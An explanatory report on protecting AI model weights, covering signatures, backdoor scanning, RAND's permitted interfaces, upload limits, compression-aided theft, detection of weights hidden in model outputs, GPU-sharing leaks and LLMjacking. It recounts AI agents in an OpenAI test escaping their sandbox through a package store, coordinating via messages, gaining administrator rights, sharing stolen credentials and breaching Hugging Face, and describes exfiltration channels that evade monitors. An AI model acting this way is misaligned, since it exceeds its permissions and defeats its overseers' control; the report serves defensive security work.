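Checking a model's hash only at download won't catch later changes to the copy on a serving machine's disk, so the machine should check the hash again each time it loads the model. This adds little time. At an assumed 2 GB per second, hashing takes 70 seconds for the 140 GB base model and 0.2 seconds for the 0.41 GB adapter. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a server whose attestation (signed evidence from the chip) includes the hash of the weights it has loaded, so that someone outside the organisation can check it too.

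### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature proves that the holder of a key approved certain files, but not that the files are safe. An adapter trained on poisoned data will still pass every check. Fogel and colleagues built a program that compares a model with its publisher's signed manifest. It accepted the original Qwen model and rejected the altered one, but they point out that it can't detect a model that was malicious when the publisher signed it.

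A signature check alone doesn't stop someone from restoring an old version. Suppose the agency withdraws an adapter because it sometimes leaves out names. Its signature is still valid, so someone with write access could put it back and the serving machines would load it. To prevent this, the machines also need a signed and dated list of the currently approved versions.

Conversion also causes trouble for honest users. A publisher may sign the 16-bit weights while many people run a 4-bit version that someone else made. Conversion changes every file, so the original signature no longer applies, and users can't tell from a mismatch whether the conversion was careful or malicious. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* calls this a "verifiability gap". The agency can avoid it by downloading the signed 16-bit model, converting it on its own machines and signing the result.

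Researchers are working on ways to identify a model after such changes, including watermarks built into its weights and cryptographic records that prove how it was trained. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats both as unfinished. It cites evidence that watermarks meant to identify a model's output can become undetectable after quantisation, fine-tuning or merging. Training records would help with an unexplained change during the run, but they wouldn't make poisoned data harmless.

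### Could tests replace write controls?

Since the agency cares about what its model does, it could in principle let staff change anything and rely on tests. Unlike signatures, tests can find a fault in a properly approved model. They are also good at finding obvious damage. A few ordinary prompts would have revealed the broken image models in the GPUHammer experiment or Grok's repeated mentions of South Africa.

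Tests are much worse at detecting backdoors. A tester who gave the altered Qwen model all 115 HarmBench requests without the trigger would have seen harmful answers 0.9% of the time, compared with 1.7% for the original, so the altered model would have looked slightly safer. On 100 harmless factual questions, the copy trained for AdvBench scored 84% and the original 87%, a difference a tester could easily attribute to chance.

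Guessing the trigger isn't practical either. There are about 2.8 trillion eight-character strings of letters and digits, even ignoring case, and trying them all at 1,000 prompts a second would take 89 years. An attacker can also use a subject as the trigger instead of a string, as Mada did.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research behind a scanner that lets testers do better than guess at what triggers a backdoor in an open model. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) describes the scanner in more detail. Models with backdoors tend to memorise the examples that taught them the behaviour, so the scanner first gets the model to repeat memorised text. It then looks for phrases that the model focuses on in isolation and that make its answers unusually predictable. The scanner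 doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because partial or approximate versions often work too.

The scanner needs the model's files, which isn't a problem for the agency, and it works best when the trigger produces a fixed output. BadEngram's backdoor lets the model answer many different requests, and a trigger that is a subject rather than a phrase would probably be harder to extract. Microsoft warns that the scanner can't catch every kind of backdoor. Five months later, Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) still argued that no tools reliably detect tampering, and called for independent auditors and standards for recording where models come from. Semgrep sells security software, but its view fits the evidence from the trigger experiments.

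Microsoft and NVIDIA reached a similar conclusion in a joint paper in October 2026 on the risks of open models. According to Help Net Security, they advise organisations to check a model's signature to confirm that the file matches the one its developer published before testing what it does. "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves," they write. If a model has no signature, they recommend recording its integrity as an open risk. They also warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its safeguards without reducing its performance on tasks, so a good score on the agency's summaries wouldn't show that the safeguards still worked.

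I think they are right that the agency should secure a model's files before testing it. If anyone can change the files, a test applies only to the copy tested, which somebody could replace later that day. Once the files are protected from changes, the result stays relevant for as long as the hashes match. Testing is still necessary, because the agency can only learn from provenance whom it is trusting. A developer could have published a bad model, or the agency's own curator could have poisoned the training set.

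The agency could therefore check the publisher's signature on the base model, fine-tune the model, scan and test the result, and sign the exact files that passed. If the publisher doesn't sign its models, the agency can record the hashes of the files it downloaded. The hashes would reveal any later change, but not whether the download was genuine.

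## Letting staff, services and AI agents use weights they cannot copy

A developer's researchers may need the weights of its best model every day, and the agency's case workers need its adapter whenever they summarise a case file. Denying them access would stop this work, but if they could read the weight files, they could keep a copy after their permission expires. The owner therefore needs ways for people and programs to use the weights without being able to read the files.

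### RAND's permitted interfaces

RAND uses the term "permitted interfaces" for arrangements that let people and software use weights without being able to copy them. A program on a protected server holds the weights, carries out operations on request and returns only the results. Even authorised researchers can't open the files. RAND recommends putting every copy of the weights behind at least one of three kinds of interface.

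One option is a service that offers a fixed set of operations, each of which the security team has reviewed and judged hard to abuse. To answer users, the service accepts text and returns tokens. For fine-tuning, RAND suggests two operations. The first runs an input through the model and returns the final layer's outputs. The second accepts gradients for those outputs, which show how the error would change with each output, and returns the gradients for the input. These two operations couldn't train the agency's adapter, because it sits inside the layers and needs gradients there. The agency would need an operation that accepts a dataset and settings, trains the adapter on the server and saves it directly to the registry.

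Reviewing an operation includes checking whether its outputs could reveal the weights, even if it never copies the files. If an operation returns the single weight at a given position, someone could call it 207 million times and have the whole adapter. RAND warns that engineers could also extract weights if the service let them choose any formula for scoring the model's errors and returned the score.

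The second kind of interface lets researchers run any code on the server but limits how much data can leave. In RAND's example, one connection only accepts code and data, while another returns results at no more than 400 KB an hour. The third is an isolated room with no network connection, where engineers can run anything and see unlimited output but can't bring electronic devices in or out. RAND considers the room promising for the most flexible work, though expensive and hard to scale. Its security also depends on people being unable to memorise or write down much.

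| Task | Does it fit a reviewed service? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Answer users' prompts | Yes | Text goes in and tokens come out |
| Run a fixed set of tests | Yes | The service can return only the scores |
| Train an adapter by a standard method | Yes | The server can do the training and keep the result |
| Try a new architecture | No | The researcher has to change the calculation itself |
| Study how the model reaches its answers (interpretability) | Mostly no | The researcher needs numbers from inside the model |
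| Debug a crash or a wrong result | Often no | The engineer may have to inspect memory that holds weights |

The last three tasks need the capped server or the isolated room, and often new tools. RAND notes that popular debugging and interpretability software gives users full access to the weights, so it fits none of RAND's interfaces.

The output cap can be a serious obstacle. Suppose an interpretability researcher wants to save the hidden state at each of the 80 layers of the agency's base model. Each hidden state has 8,192 two-byte numbers, so she would export 1.3 MB per token. RAND suggests a quota of 1 GB a month per researcher, which she would use up after about 760 tokens, or roughly a page of text. She would have to do the analysis on the server and export only a graph or a few statistics.

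The agency's training service should also cap the size of each job's metrics, at least if the engineer can supply her own code. She is allowed to read the metrics, and her code could write the adapter's weights into them. Recording the error at each of 10,000 training steps takes about 40 KB, so a limit of 1 MB per job would hardly affect ordinary training, but she would need more than 400 jobs to copy out the whole adapter.

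### Approval by two people, expiry, few copies and logs

Some people can still bypass the interfaces, because somebody has to maintain the interfaces' code and copy the weights to new data centres. RAND suggests allowing at most 100 people to use the capped server, 50 to use the isolated room and 20 to make copies. It recommends four further controls, which deal with different failures.

Approval by two people protects against a single dishonest employee or stolen account. In the earlier example, an attacker had a chance of just under 10% each year of corrupting or hacking at least one of 20 people. The chance of getting at least two is less than 0.5% if the attempts are independent. That assumption is optimistic, because one phishing campaign could catch two colleagues and a busy approver might agree to everything. RAND stresses that nobody should be able to bypass the second approval, for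 instance by forcing a code change through or editing the files directly. RAND also wants several people, including a senior executive, to approve each request for a full copy of the weights.

Short-lived credentials limit the damage from stolen passwords or tokens and from forgotten accounts. RAND recommends that nobody have persistent access to the weights.

Storing weights centrally prevents a forgotten copy on a less secure machine from undermining the protection of the others. RAND recommends keeping weights in a few centrally managed locations and giving researchers no way to make extra copies. The agency could delete its checkpoints after training and have the four serving machines load the adapter without caching it on disk. That would reduce the 23 lasting copies counted earlier to five: one in the registry and one in each serving machine's GPU memory.

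Logs help the owner notice misuse and investigate it afterwards. RAND recommends keeping them in a system that accepts new entries but doesn't allow edits, so that an intruder can't erase the evidence. It also suggests placing a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has reason to use, and raising an alarm if anyone opens it, though many of its experts thought such traps were ineffective.

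### Insider programmes

Some people still have legitimate access under these controls, so RAND also recommends a programme against insider threats. It includes background checks for all employees and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. Staff should know that the organisation monitors how they use the weights, since this may deter theft. They should also have an easy way to report suspicious behaviour.

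RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40% of those cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. That is a good reason to make reporting easy, but it also suggests colleagues noticed nothing in most cases. The figure covers only people who were caught, so it is weak evidence about more careful thieves. An insider programme can supplement technical limits but can't replace them.

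The list of recommended measures has grown since 2024. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls against organised cybercrime and insiders. RAND expects organisations to be able to implement them in six to 12 months.

### How much an upload limit delays a thief

An upload limit restricts how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. The time a thief needs to copy a file is its size divided by that rate. The agency's 140 GB base model is 1.12 trillion bits, so copying it at 100 megabits per second takes about 3.1 hours.

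| What the thief copies | Size | At 100 Mbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s | At 400 KB an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion-parameter model, 16 bits per weight | 2 TB | 44 hours | 185 days | 571 years |
| Agency's base model, 16 bits | 140 GB | 3.1 hours | 13 days | 40 years |
| Agency's base model, 4 bits | 35 GB | 47 minutes | 3.2 days | 10 years |
| Agency's adapter, 16 bits | 0.4 GB | 32 seconds | 53 minutes | 42 days |
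| Agency's adapter, 4 bits | 0.1 GB | 8 seconds | 13 minutes | 10 days |

Upload limits protect large models but not adapters. At a limit of 1 megabit per second, copying a trillion-parameter model would take about six months, which would give its owner time to notice the theft, but copying the agency's adapter would take less than an hour.

A stricter limit doesn't solve the problem. RAND suggests allowing less than 1% of the weights' size to leave each year. For a 0.41 GB adapter, that would be 4.1 MB a year, or about four pages of plain text a day, which the agency's case workers would use up almost immediately. A reviewed service and a small number of copies protect the adapter better because they make the file harder to reach.

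Even for large models, the total across all users matters more than the limit for each one. With a quota of 1 GB a month each, one researcher would need 1,000 months to copy a 1 TB model, but 50 researchers would need only 20. RAND also recommends assuming that the model is at least ten times smaller than its files, since a thief might settle for fewer bits per weight or only part of the model. On that assumption, the 50 researchers would need two months. One researcher's monthly quota is enough to copy the agency's adapter twice.

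RAND's experts had a heated debate about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. They may have disagreed partly because a limit that barely affects a text service could make interpretability research nearly impossible.

### What compression does to these figures

A thief can compress the weights much more than someone who wants to run the model straight away, because the thief can restore the lost performance later on other machines. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) divided each layer's weights into small groups and replaced each group with a close match from a short list. They then decompressed the model and trained it further to restore its performance.

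They reduced Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, to 1.15 bits per weight. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. They call this 16-fold compression, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. The repair used a billion tokens of text, about 0.01% of the number used in the original training.

Results were worse for a larger model, Qwen2-7B, which fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per weight and to 65.5% at 3 bits. The researchers used only 50 million tokens to repair it, so more training might have helped. They also found signs that Llama 3 70B might compress 160-fold, but they measured only how closely the compressed weights matched the originals and didn't fully evaluate the model.

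If 16-fold compression worked on the agency's base model, the 140 GB would shrink to 8.75 GB. Copying it would then take 19 hours instead of 13 days at 1 megabit per second, and 12 minutes at 100 megabits per second. If an owner sets a transfer limit based on the size of the files on disk, someone could therefore copy the weights much sooner than the owner expects.

Brown and colleagues also considered a thief who has taken over a serving machine and hides the weights in its answers to users. They assumed that the thief controls 200,000 accounts, that each account receives 240,000 bits of text a day, and that a tenth of those bits carry stolen data, for a total of 0.6 GB a day. At that rate, stealing a model with 1.8 trillion parameters would take 6,000 days, or about 188 days with 32-fold compression. If the owner has a 0.1% chance of detecting the theft each day, compression raises the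 thief's chance of finishing undetected from about 0.2% to 83%.

These figures rest on assumptions that favour the thief. At roughly 28-fold compression, even the small Qwen model's score dropped to 48.4%, and an owner is probably more likely to notice a faster leak. But the comparison is still a good argument for strict limits, because a limit that seems to leave the defender a wide safety margin may not do so once the thief compresses the weights.

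### Checking whether answers contain hidden data

A serving machine has to send answers to users, so its owner can't block all outgoing data. An intruder who controls the machine could hide the weights in those answers, for example by using "large" for a 0 and "big" for a 1, and the answers would still read normally.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking a random sample of answers on a separate, trusted server. A model chooses each token using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the owner records the prompt, the answer and the seed, the trusted server can calculate which token the model should have chosen at each step. This takes less GPU time than generating the answer again, because the server can process the whole recorded text in one pass.

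Uncompromised machines don't always produce the same token, because small rounding differences can change the result when two tokens are almost tied. In the researchers' tests, about 2% of tokens could differ for this reason. An intruder can still hide data in the choice between near-tied tokens, but on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the check reduced the amount to less than 0.5% of what could be hidden without it. The researchers estimate that stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

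The scheme assumes that the intruder can't alter the log, tamper with the trusted server that checks answers, predict which answers it will check or get data out some other way. The owner should therefore put different people in charge of the serving machines, the log and the checking server.

In a follow-up paper, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) found that these checks are difficult to turn into a usable alarm. They tried raising an alarm at the first token that the earlier method rated as dangerous. Over 250 answers, this flagged between 98% and 100% of normal traffic streams. Rinberg and colleagues hadn't specified how to combine results over time, so this tested one way to use their method.

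The newer method collects evidence across many answers and gives more weight to mismatches that a near-tie can't explain. It keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, as long as normal traffic stays similar to the traffic used to set it up. It raised an alarm in every simulated attack by an intruder who didn't know the seed, on all four models, typically after 6 to 14 answers. An intruder who knew the seed could use only the near-ties. On one model, such an intruder leaked 0.03 bits per token for 250 answers without detection.

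Suppose the agency's service produces 5 million tokens a day. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking the 0.4 GB adapter would take about 58 years, and the monitor might well catch the intruder in that time. Checking answers can therefore protect an adapter from being leaked this way, which an ordinary upload limit can't do. But a 32-byte decryption key would leak in about 8,500 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens each. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that small secrets remain exposed, so the agency should keep keys off the serving machines where it can.

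### What developers say they do

Anthropic has given the clearest public account of upload limits at a leading developer. In May 2025, it announced that it had introduced more than 100 security controls under its ASL-3 standard. Its scaling policy at the time tied stricter security measures, called ASL standards, to more capable models. The controls included two-person approval for access to weights, a rule that staff computers run only approved programs, and "preliminary" limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights. They mainly target non-state attackers, and Anthropic expected its first version to be imperfect.

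OpenAI published more recent details in August 2026, after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to its technical report, OpenAI restricted outbound connections from its research machines to a list of approved destinations. It also moved the weights of the models most involved into restricted storage and removed the other available copies from their original research locations.

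Outsiders have checked only some of this.

| Claim | Outside check |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's two-person approval, approved software and upload limits | None named in its announcement; this is the company's own account |
| OpenAI's explanation of how its agents got out | CrowdStrike, a security company that OpenAI hired, helped to validate key findings |
| How OpenAI's agents behaved | METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, carried out an assessment |
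| OpenAI's new network limits and restricted storage | OpenAI's own account |

To establish that the repairs work after an incident, an outside team would have to try to copy weights through the new controls. Confirming how the incident happened isn't enough. An Anthropic employee co-wrote both papers on checking answers, which suggests the company is interested in the method but doesn't show that Anthropic uses it.

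### Credentials for AI agents

An AI agent that can start training jobs or install software holds credentials, so it is a principal and needs a row in the permission table. An agent can try many more ways of using a credential than an employee has time to try. OpenAI's experience in July 2026 shows which kinds of access can be too broad.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents in an isolated environment but let them install software from Artifactory, a package store on OpenAI's own network. The agents used the store to reach the internet, then broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems while looking for material related to their tests. The table lists each kind of access described in OpenAI's report, with a narrower alternative.

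| Access that was too broad | What the agents did with it | Narrower alternative |
|---|---|---|
| One Artifactory credential shared by many jobs | Left messages for one another, then used a flaw to gain administrator rights | A separate credential for each run that can only read packages |
| Anonymous tokens that lasted a year | Obtained access that no named account was responsible for | Named tokens that expire when the run ends |
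| Signing-key material that anonymous users could read | Made new administrator tokens | A signing device that never reveals its key |
| A package store that could contact other websites | Sent requests that the isolated environment blocked | A store that holds approved packages and has no outside connection |
| A web cache that also passed on requests to write | Created a repository on Hugging Face in May, in an unrelated job | A read-only collection of saved pages |

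After finding that agents had taken over Artifactory, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new jobs on 5 and 6 July and resumed the tests on 7 July, but on 8 July agents reached the internet through the rebuilt Artifactory. It had become a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler, because it used its own network access on behalf of agents that had none. OpenAI now bars its high-risk jobs from direct and indirect internet access, except through a cached service for particular tasks, and enforces network limits in two independent places.

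On 27 June, an OpenAI monitoring tool had also alerted staff to suspicious activity, which they traced to agents using Artifactory to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop. For the most serious alerts from its expanded monitoring of models' reasoning, OpenAI now expects teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The agency could adopt a similar rule and give whoever is on call the authority to stop a job.

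Suppose the agency wants an agent to find a good learning rate for its adapter. With the engineer's account, the agent could do everything she can, so the agency should give each run of the agent its own identity and record who started it. That identity would let the agent start jobs on one base model and one training set, up to a fixed number of GPU hours, and read the resulting metrics. The agent wouldn't need to read the adapter, change the training code or contact the internet. Its credential would expire when it finished, or after 24 hours if it got stuck.

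When an agent acts for someone, the system should allow only what both of them may do. If that person loses access to a team's data halfway through a run, the agent should lose it too. Any agents it starts should have their own identities, only permissions that it already has, and access that expires no later than its own.

OpenAI's agents also shared stolen credentials through their message board. Tying a credential to the machine that runs the agent would make a shared copy useless elsewhere. Alternatively, a separate program could hold the credential and add it to approved requests, so that the agent never sees it.

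An agent's approval shouldn't count towards the two people needed to release a model or copy its weights. Otherwise, an engineer could make a request and have an agent she controls approve it.

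## Restricting access to GPU clusters

Reviewed services and short-lived credentials can protect the agency's adapter only if the machines that serve it are secure. Other departments' programs run beside the agency's model on the shared cluster. If one of them can read a serving machine's memory, it can get the adapter without the registry's permission.

### From a submitted job to the hardware

When the fine-tuning engineer submits a training job, the scheduler, which assigns work to machines, picks a server (called a node) with free GPUs and starts the job there. The job usually runs in a container, which packages a program with the software it needs and separates it from other programs on the node. Containers on the same node share one operating system and one driver, the software that passes work to the GPUs. The job reads its files from shared storage, and if it needs several nodes,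 they exchange data over a high-speed network.

Each node also has a management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators remotely switch the node on, reinstall its operating system and update its firmware (the software built into the hardware).

| Layer | What control of it gives |
|---|---|
| Scheduler | The ability to run any program on any node, often under any user's account |
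| Container software | Everything on the node, if a program can get out of its container |
| Driver | The memory of every program that uses the node's GPUs |
| GPU | The weights and key-value cache in its memory |
| High-speed network | Data passing between nodes, and on a badly configured network, parts of their memory |
| Shared storage | Stored models, checkpoints and training sets |
| Management controller | The whole node, even after somebody has reinstalled its operating system |

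Protection at one layer does little against someone who controls a layer beneath it. A container can stop a job from opening another job's files, but it can't restrict an administrator of the operating system it runs on. The agency's permission table therefore needs rows for the people who run the lower layers, even if none of them has any reason to read a case file.

### What a job can read

Permission to submit a job can give a user access to the weights, because the submitter chooses the program and it runs where the models are. The program can read whatever the job's account can open, plus whatever the node makes available to it, such as a connected storage folder or a disk of cached models.

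If all training jobs ran under one account that could open every team's folder, as in the ModeLeak test, an engineer on any team could copy the other 11 adapters into her own results folder.

Files on shared storage can be exposed even when folder permissions are set correctly. Many shared file systems identify the user by a number that the node sends with each request. A program with administrator rights on the node can send any number, so it can open any folder that the node can reach. An auditor would learn more by submitting an ordinary job that lists every file and network address it can reach than by checking folder permissions alone.

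SC Media's *Dead drops in public* reports that in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents got code running in one production container environment and then gained administrator rights over several internal clusters.

### Three ways to share a GPU

In time slicing, several programs take turns on the whole GPU. Each has its own memory addresses, so it shouldn't be able to read another's data. But nothing reserves memory for each program, and a program that fills the memory or crashes the GPU can stop the others. The GPUHammer attack also required time slicing.

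Hardware partitioning divides a GPU into fixed parts. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) creates up to seven partitions, each with its own processors, memory and share of the cache. Partitioning suits small models better than the agency's. An 80 GB GPU can provide two partitions of about 40 GB. The base model at 4 bits takes up 35 GB, leaving about 5 GB for the key-value cache. By NVIDIA's figure for cache memory per token, that is enough for about 16,000 tokens, which a long case file could exceed. At 16 bits the model needs at least two whole GPUs, so it cannot run in a partition.

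The third method gives each job one or more whole GPUs. Jobs on the same node still share its driver and operating system, unless the operator reserves the entire node for one tenant.

| Method | What each tenant has to itself | What tenants still share |
|---|---|---|
| Time slicing | Its turn on the GPU and its own memory addresses | The GPU's memory, caches and processors; the driver; the node |
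| Hardware partition | Some of the GPU's processors, memory and cache | The driver, the node and some of the GPU's circuits |
| Whole GPU | All of that GPU | The driver and the node |
| Whole node | The GPUs, driver, operating system and local disks | The network, shared storage and management system |

Even a whole node has a next tenant, who may find data that the last one left behind.

### Published weaknesses

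*LeftoverLocals* (2024) describes how data can leak between programs through a GPU's local memory, a small, fast store for intermediate results. In its tests, one program kept writing known values to local memory while another read that memory without writing to it first. On affected GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm and AMD, the second program could recover the first one's values. The leak didn't appear on the NVIDIA GPUs tested, though earlier academic work had found NVIDIA GPUs leaking data between programs, even across virtual machines.

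AMD responded with a mode that clears local memory between programs and stops them from running at the same time. Administrators had to turn the mode on, so installing the update wasn't enough to protect a shared cluster.

A more serious weakness was in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, the software that gives containers access to a node's GPUs. In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed that the flaw, CVE-2025-23266, let a malicious container take over the node. It affected the toolkit up to version 1.17.7 and the GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit across a cluster, up to version 25.3.0. NVIDIA fixed it in toolkit version 1.17.8 and GPU Operator version 25.3.1. On an unpatched node, an attacker in another department could have read the agency's adapter and any case text in memory. Hardware partitions wouldn't have prevented this, because the attacker would have had administrator rights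 over the machine that manages them.

Newer research casts doubt on the partitions themselves. In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) tested NVIDIA's GH200, which links a CPU and a GPU so that the GPU can use the CPU's memory directly. The chip counts how often the GPU uses each 64 KB block of that memory. By default, the driver moves a block into the GPU's own memory after 256 uses, because access is faster there.

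The researchers found that all partitions draw on the same limited pool of counters. When a second program used roughly 360 to 380 other blocks, the first program tended to lose its count, and its block stayed where it was. The effect was the same whether or not the programs shared a partition. The partitions also share a driver, which moved blocks more slowly when a neighbour kept it busy. A program can therefore learn something about its neighbour by timing its own memory accesses.

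They used this in two ways. One was a covert channel, in which two cooperating programs pass data that the rules don't allow them to exchange. It carried about 8,500 bits a second between partitions, with 1.5% of the bits wrong. That is more than nine times the 400 KB an hour that RAND suggests for a capped server. Ignoring errors, the agency's 0.41 GB adapter would cross in about four and a half days, and a 32-byte decryption key in a fraction of a second.

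In a side-channel attack, a spy observes a neighbouring workload without its cooperation. Using the shared counters, the researchers could tell ten GPU programs apart with 94% accuracy, provided those programs used the CPU's memory. By measuring delays in the driver, they could identify language models with roughly 90% accuracy and estimate how many tokens a model had processed, with an average error of 4.6. They didn't recover weights or prompt text this way.

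NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it doesn't consider the leak a security issue, because it is coarse and untrusted tenants don't share NVLink, the connection between its chips. They reply that their attacks don't require tenants to share it. NVIDIA's answer is fairly convincing for the side channel, since the length of a prompt reveals little about a case file, but less so for the covert channel, which could carry an entire adapter past a network rule. Using the covert channel requires a program that can already read the adapter, so the agency would mainly have to worry about malicious code in its own jobs. The researchers also tested only the GH200, so partitions on an ordinary H100 server may not leak in the same way.

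### When the thief wants the GPUs

Some intruders want only the agency's hardware, not its adapter. Compute theft means running programs on someone else's GPUs or other accelerators without permission. Security companies often call this LLMjacking, a term they also use for stealing access to commercial models. Neither kind of theft requires permission to read weights, so controls on the weight files don't prevent them.

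The security company Symantec measured demand for unprotected AI services with a honeypot, a decoy that imitated one. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* reports that the decoy logged more than 127,000 external requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most came from people or programs looking for usable models, trying stolen keys or searching for exposed configuration files. One operator sent the full instructions for an attack program, which would have used the stolen model to plan break-ins for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The honeypot didn't run the attacker's tools, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* points out, so the instructions show what the operator intended but not whether the program worked.

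A single scanner can send thousands of requests, so 127,000 requests doesn't mean 127,000 attacks, but other decoys have attracted similar traffic. Techzine's *first large scale llmjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports 35,000 attack sessions on another company's honeypots between December 2025 and January 2026. In *How many states are there in the United States?*, Stevens (2026) found many requests in honeypot logs that contained only the title question. Any working model can answer it, so senders can use it to check whether a model is open to strangers.

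Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes Google's investigation into the resale of stolen AI access. Some groups break into companies' cloud accounts, while others run "LLM Mixers", services that pool stolen access and sell subscriptions to it. One mixer, Jet Night, charged about $60 a month for unlimited use, compared with $100 to $250 for a similar legitimate subscription. A supplier of stolen keys for Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, leaving the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. Covering that bill would take a month's fees from about 16,000 subscribers, which supports Google's view that the service can make a profit only with stolen keys.

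Resellers can use ordinary gateway software that combines many keys behind one address, such as the gateways listed in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Companies use this software to manage several models, but it can also hide individual customers' traffic from a provider's safety monitoring. LB.ua reports that Google found access on sale at discounts of up to 97%, with some sellers promising a free replacement if the provider blocks the account.

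ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度*, a Japanese article about Google's September report, describes an intruder who entered a company's cloud account with a token a developer had accidentally exposed. The intruder created a service account with permission to edit the project, applied for a larger NVIDIA GPU quota and ran several large machines at the company's expense. The quota offered little protection because the intruder could use the same stolen access to request more GPUs.

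Attackers can also steal compute and models from the same places. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that a group with alleged links to China is suspected of running open-weight models inside other organisations' cloud accounts, where no commercial provider could monitor its prompts. It also describes several extortion cases in which attackers took proprietary models, including one from a healthcare company. Google didn't name the victims, and "proprietary model" may not mean a complete set of weights, but these cases are at least as strong evidence as the Fireworks breach that criminals now steal models.

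The agency owns its GPUs, so unauthorized use wouldn't cause a sudden bill from a cloud provider. At most, its staff would notice longer queues. In IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*, Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig warns that an attacker who uses few tokens may escape attention. The same is probably true of one who uses a few idle GPUs at night.

### A least-privilege design for the agency's cluster

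The agency could combine seven controls.

| Control | Rule on the agency's cluster | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Separate projects | Each case team has its own project and storage | One team's jobs reading another's files |
| Per-job identities | Each job gets a new identity for one base model and one training set, which expires within 24 hours | Use of stolen credentials |
| Approved images | Jobs start only from container packages ("images") that the release program has signed | Malicious containers |
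| No default internet access | Jobs can reach their storage and a read-only store of approved packages | Copying weights out and fetching attack tools |
| Quotas | Each project has a weekly limit on GPU hours, which its own members can't raise | Compute theft |
| Wiping between tenants | The node clears its memory and local disks before another team's job starts | Leftover weights and case text |
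| Separate administration | Firmware staff can't submit jobs, and job administrators can't reach the management controllers | One person controlling every layer |

Per-job identities probably deserve the most effort. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* found that 83% of the compromises it covered relied on compromised identities. A stolen identity that expires with its job is worth much less to someone reselling access than a permanent key. The storage system has to verify the job's identity itself, because a user ID sent by the node is very weak evidence of who is making the request. Model servers need short-lived credentials too. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* recommends short-lived tokens over API keys alone, even for servers reachable only from a company's own network.

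Quotas should apply to the whole project rather than to each identity. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes Google's description of an attacker who evaded rate limits by continually creating and deleting service accounts. A project-wide limit would have counted the usage of all those accounts together. The permission table should also have separate rows for the permission to create identities and the permission to turn services on. The second is included because, in several of Google's cases, the victim had turned its AI services off and the intruder turned them back on.

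A usage limit can take effect within minutes. Business Standard's *LLMJacking* describes a case from May 2026 in which an attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before throttling restricted the rest. A limit can also cap losses. On the agency's cluster, a training job that uses eight GPUs for 24 hours takes 192 GPU hours, so a team with a weekly limit of 200 GPU hours could run one such job a week. If a GPU hour costs an assumed $3, an intruder in that team's project could steal at most $600 of computing a week.

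Allowing only approved images would have made the Container Toolkit flaw harder to exploit, because an attacker couldn't have started their own container. The toolkit would still need patching, since it runs on the node and not in the image. Approved images also need updates, because they can contain old software with known flaws, and engineers will need a quick way to get new packages approved.

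An H100 can write to its main memory at about 3 TB a second, so overwriting all 80 GB takes less than a tenth of a second. But LeftoverLocals showed that data can also remain in the GPU's smaller memories, and the CPU's memory and local disks may hold copies too. Restarting the node clears more of these but can take several minutes, and the next job still has to load its model. At 2 GB a second, loading the agency's 140 GB base model takes 70 seconds.

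Wiping a node does not remove tampered firmware, which is the main reason to have different administrators manage firmware and jobs. Someone who managed both could alter a node's management controller and then use it to read whatever later jobs loaded. With separate roles, a dishonest firmware administrator can still do harm, but can less easily choose which job runs on the altered node. Limiting what administrators can read from memory requires confidential computing, which encrypts data while the chip is using it.

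### Idle GPUs and other objections

Operators share GPUs because dedicated ones are often idle. Suppose each of the 12 teams needs two GPUs to run its model at 16 bits and uses them 20% of the time. Giving each team its own GPUs would take 24, which would be idle 80% of the time. A shared pool of 12 could serve six teams at once. If the teams' busy periods are independent, more than six would need GPUs at the same time only 0.4% of the time. Using 12 fewer GPUs would save about $315,000 a year at $3 per GPU-hour.

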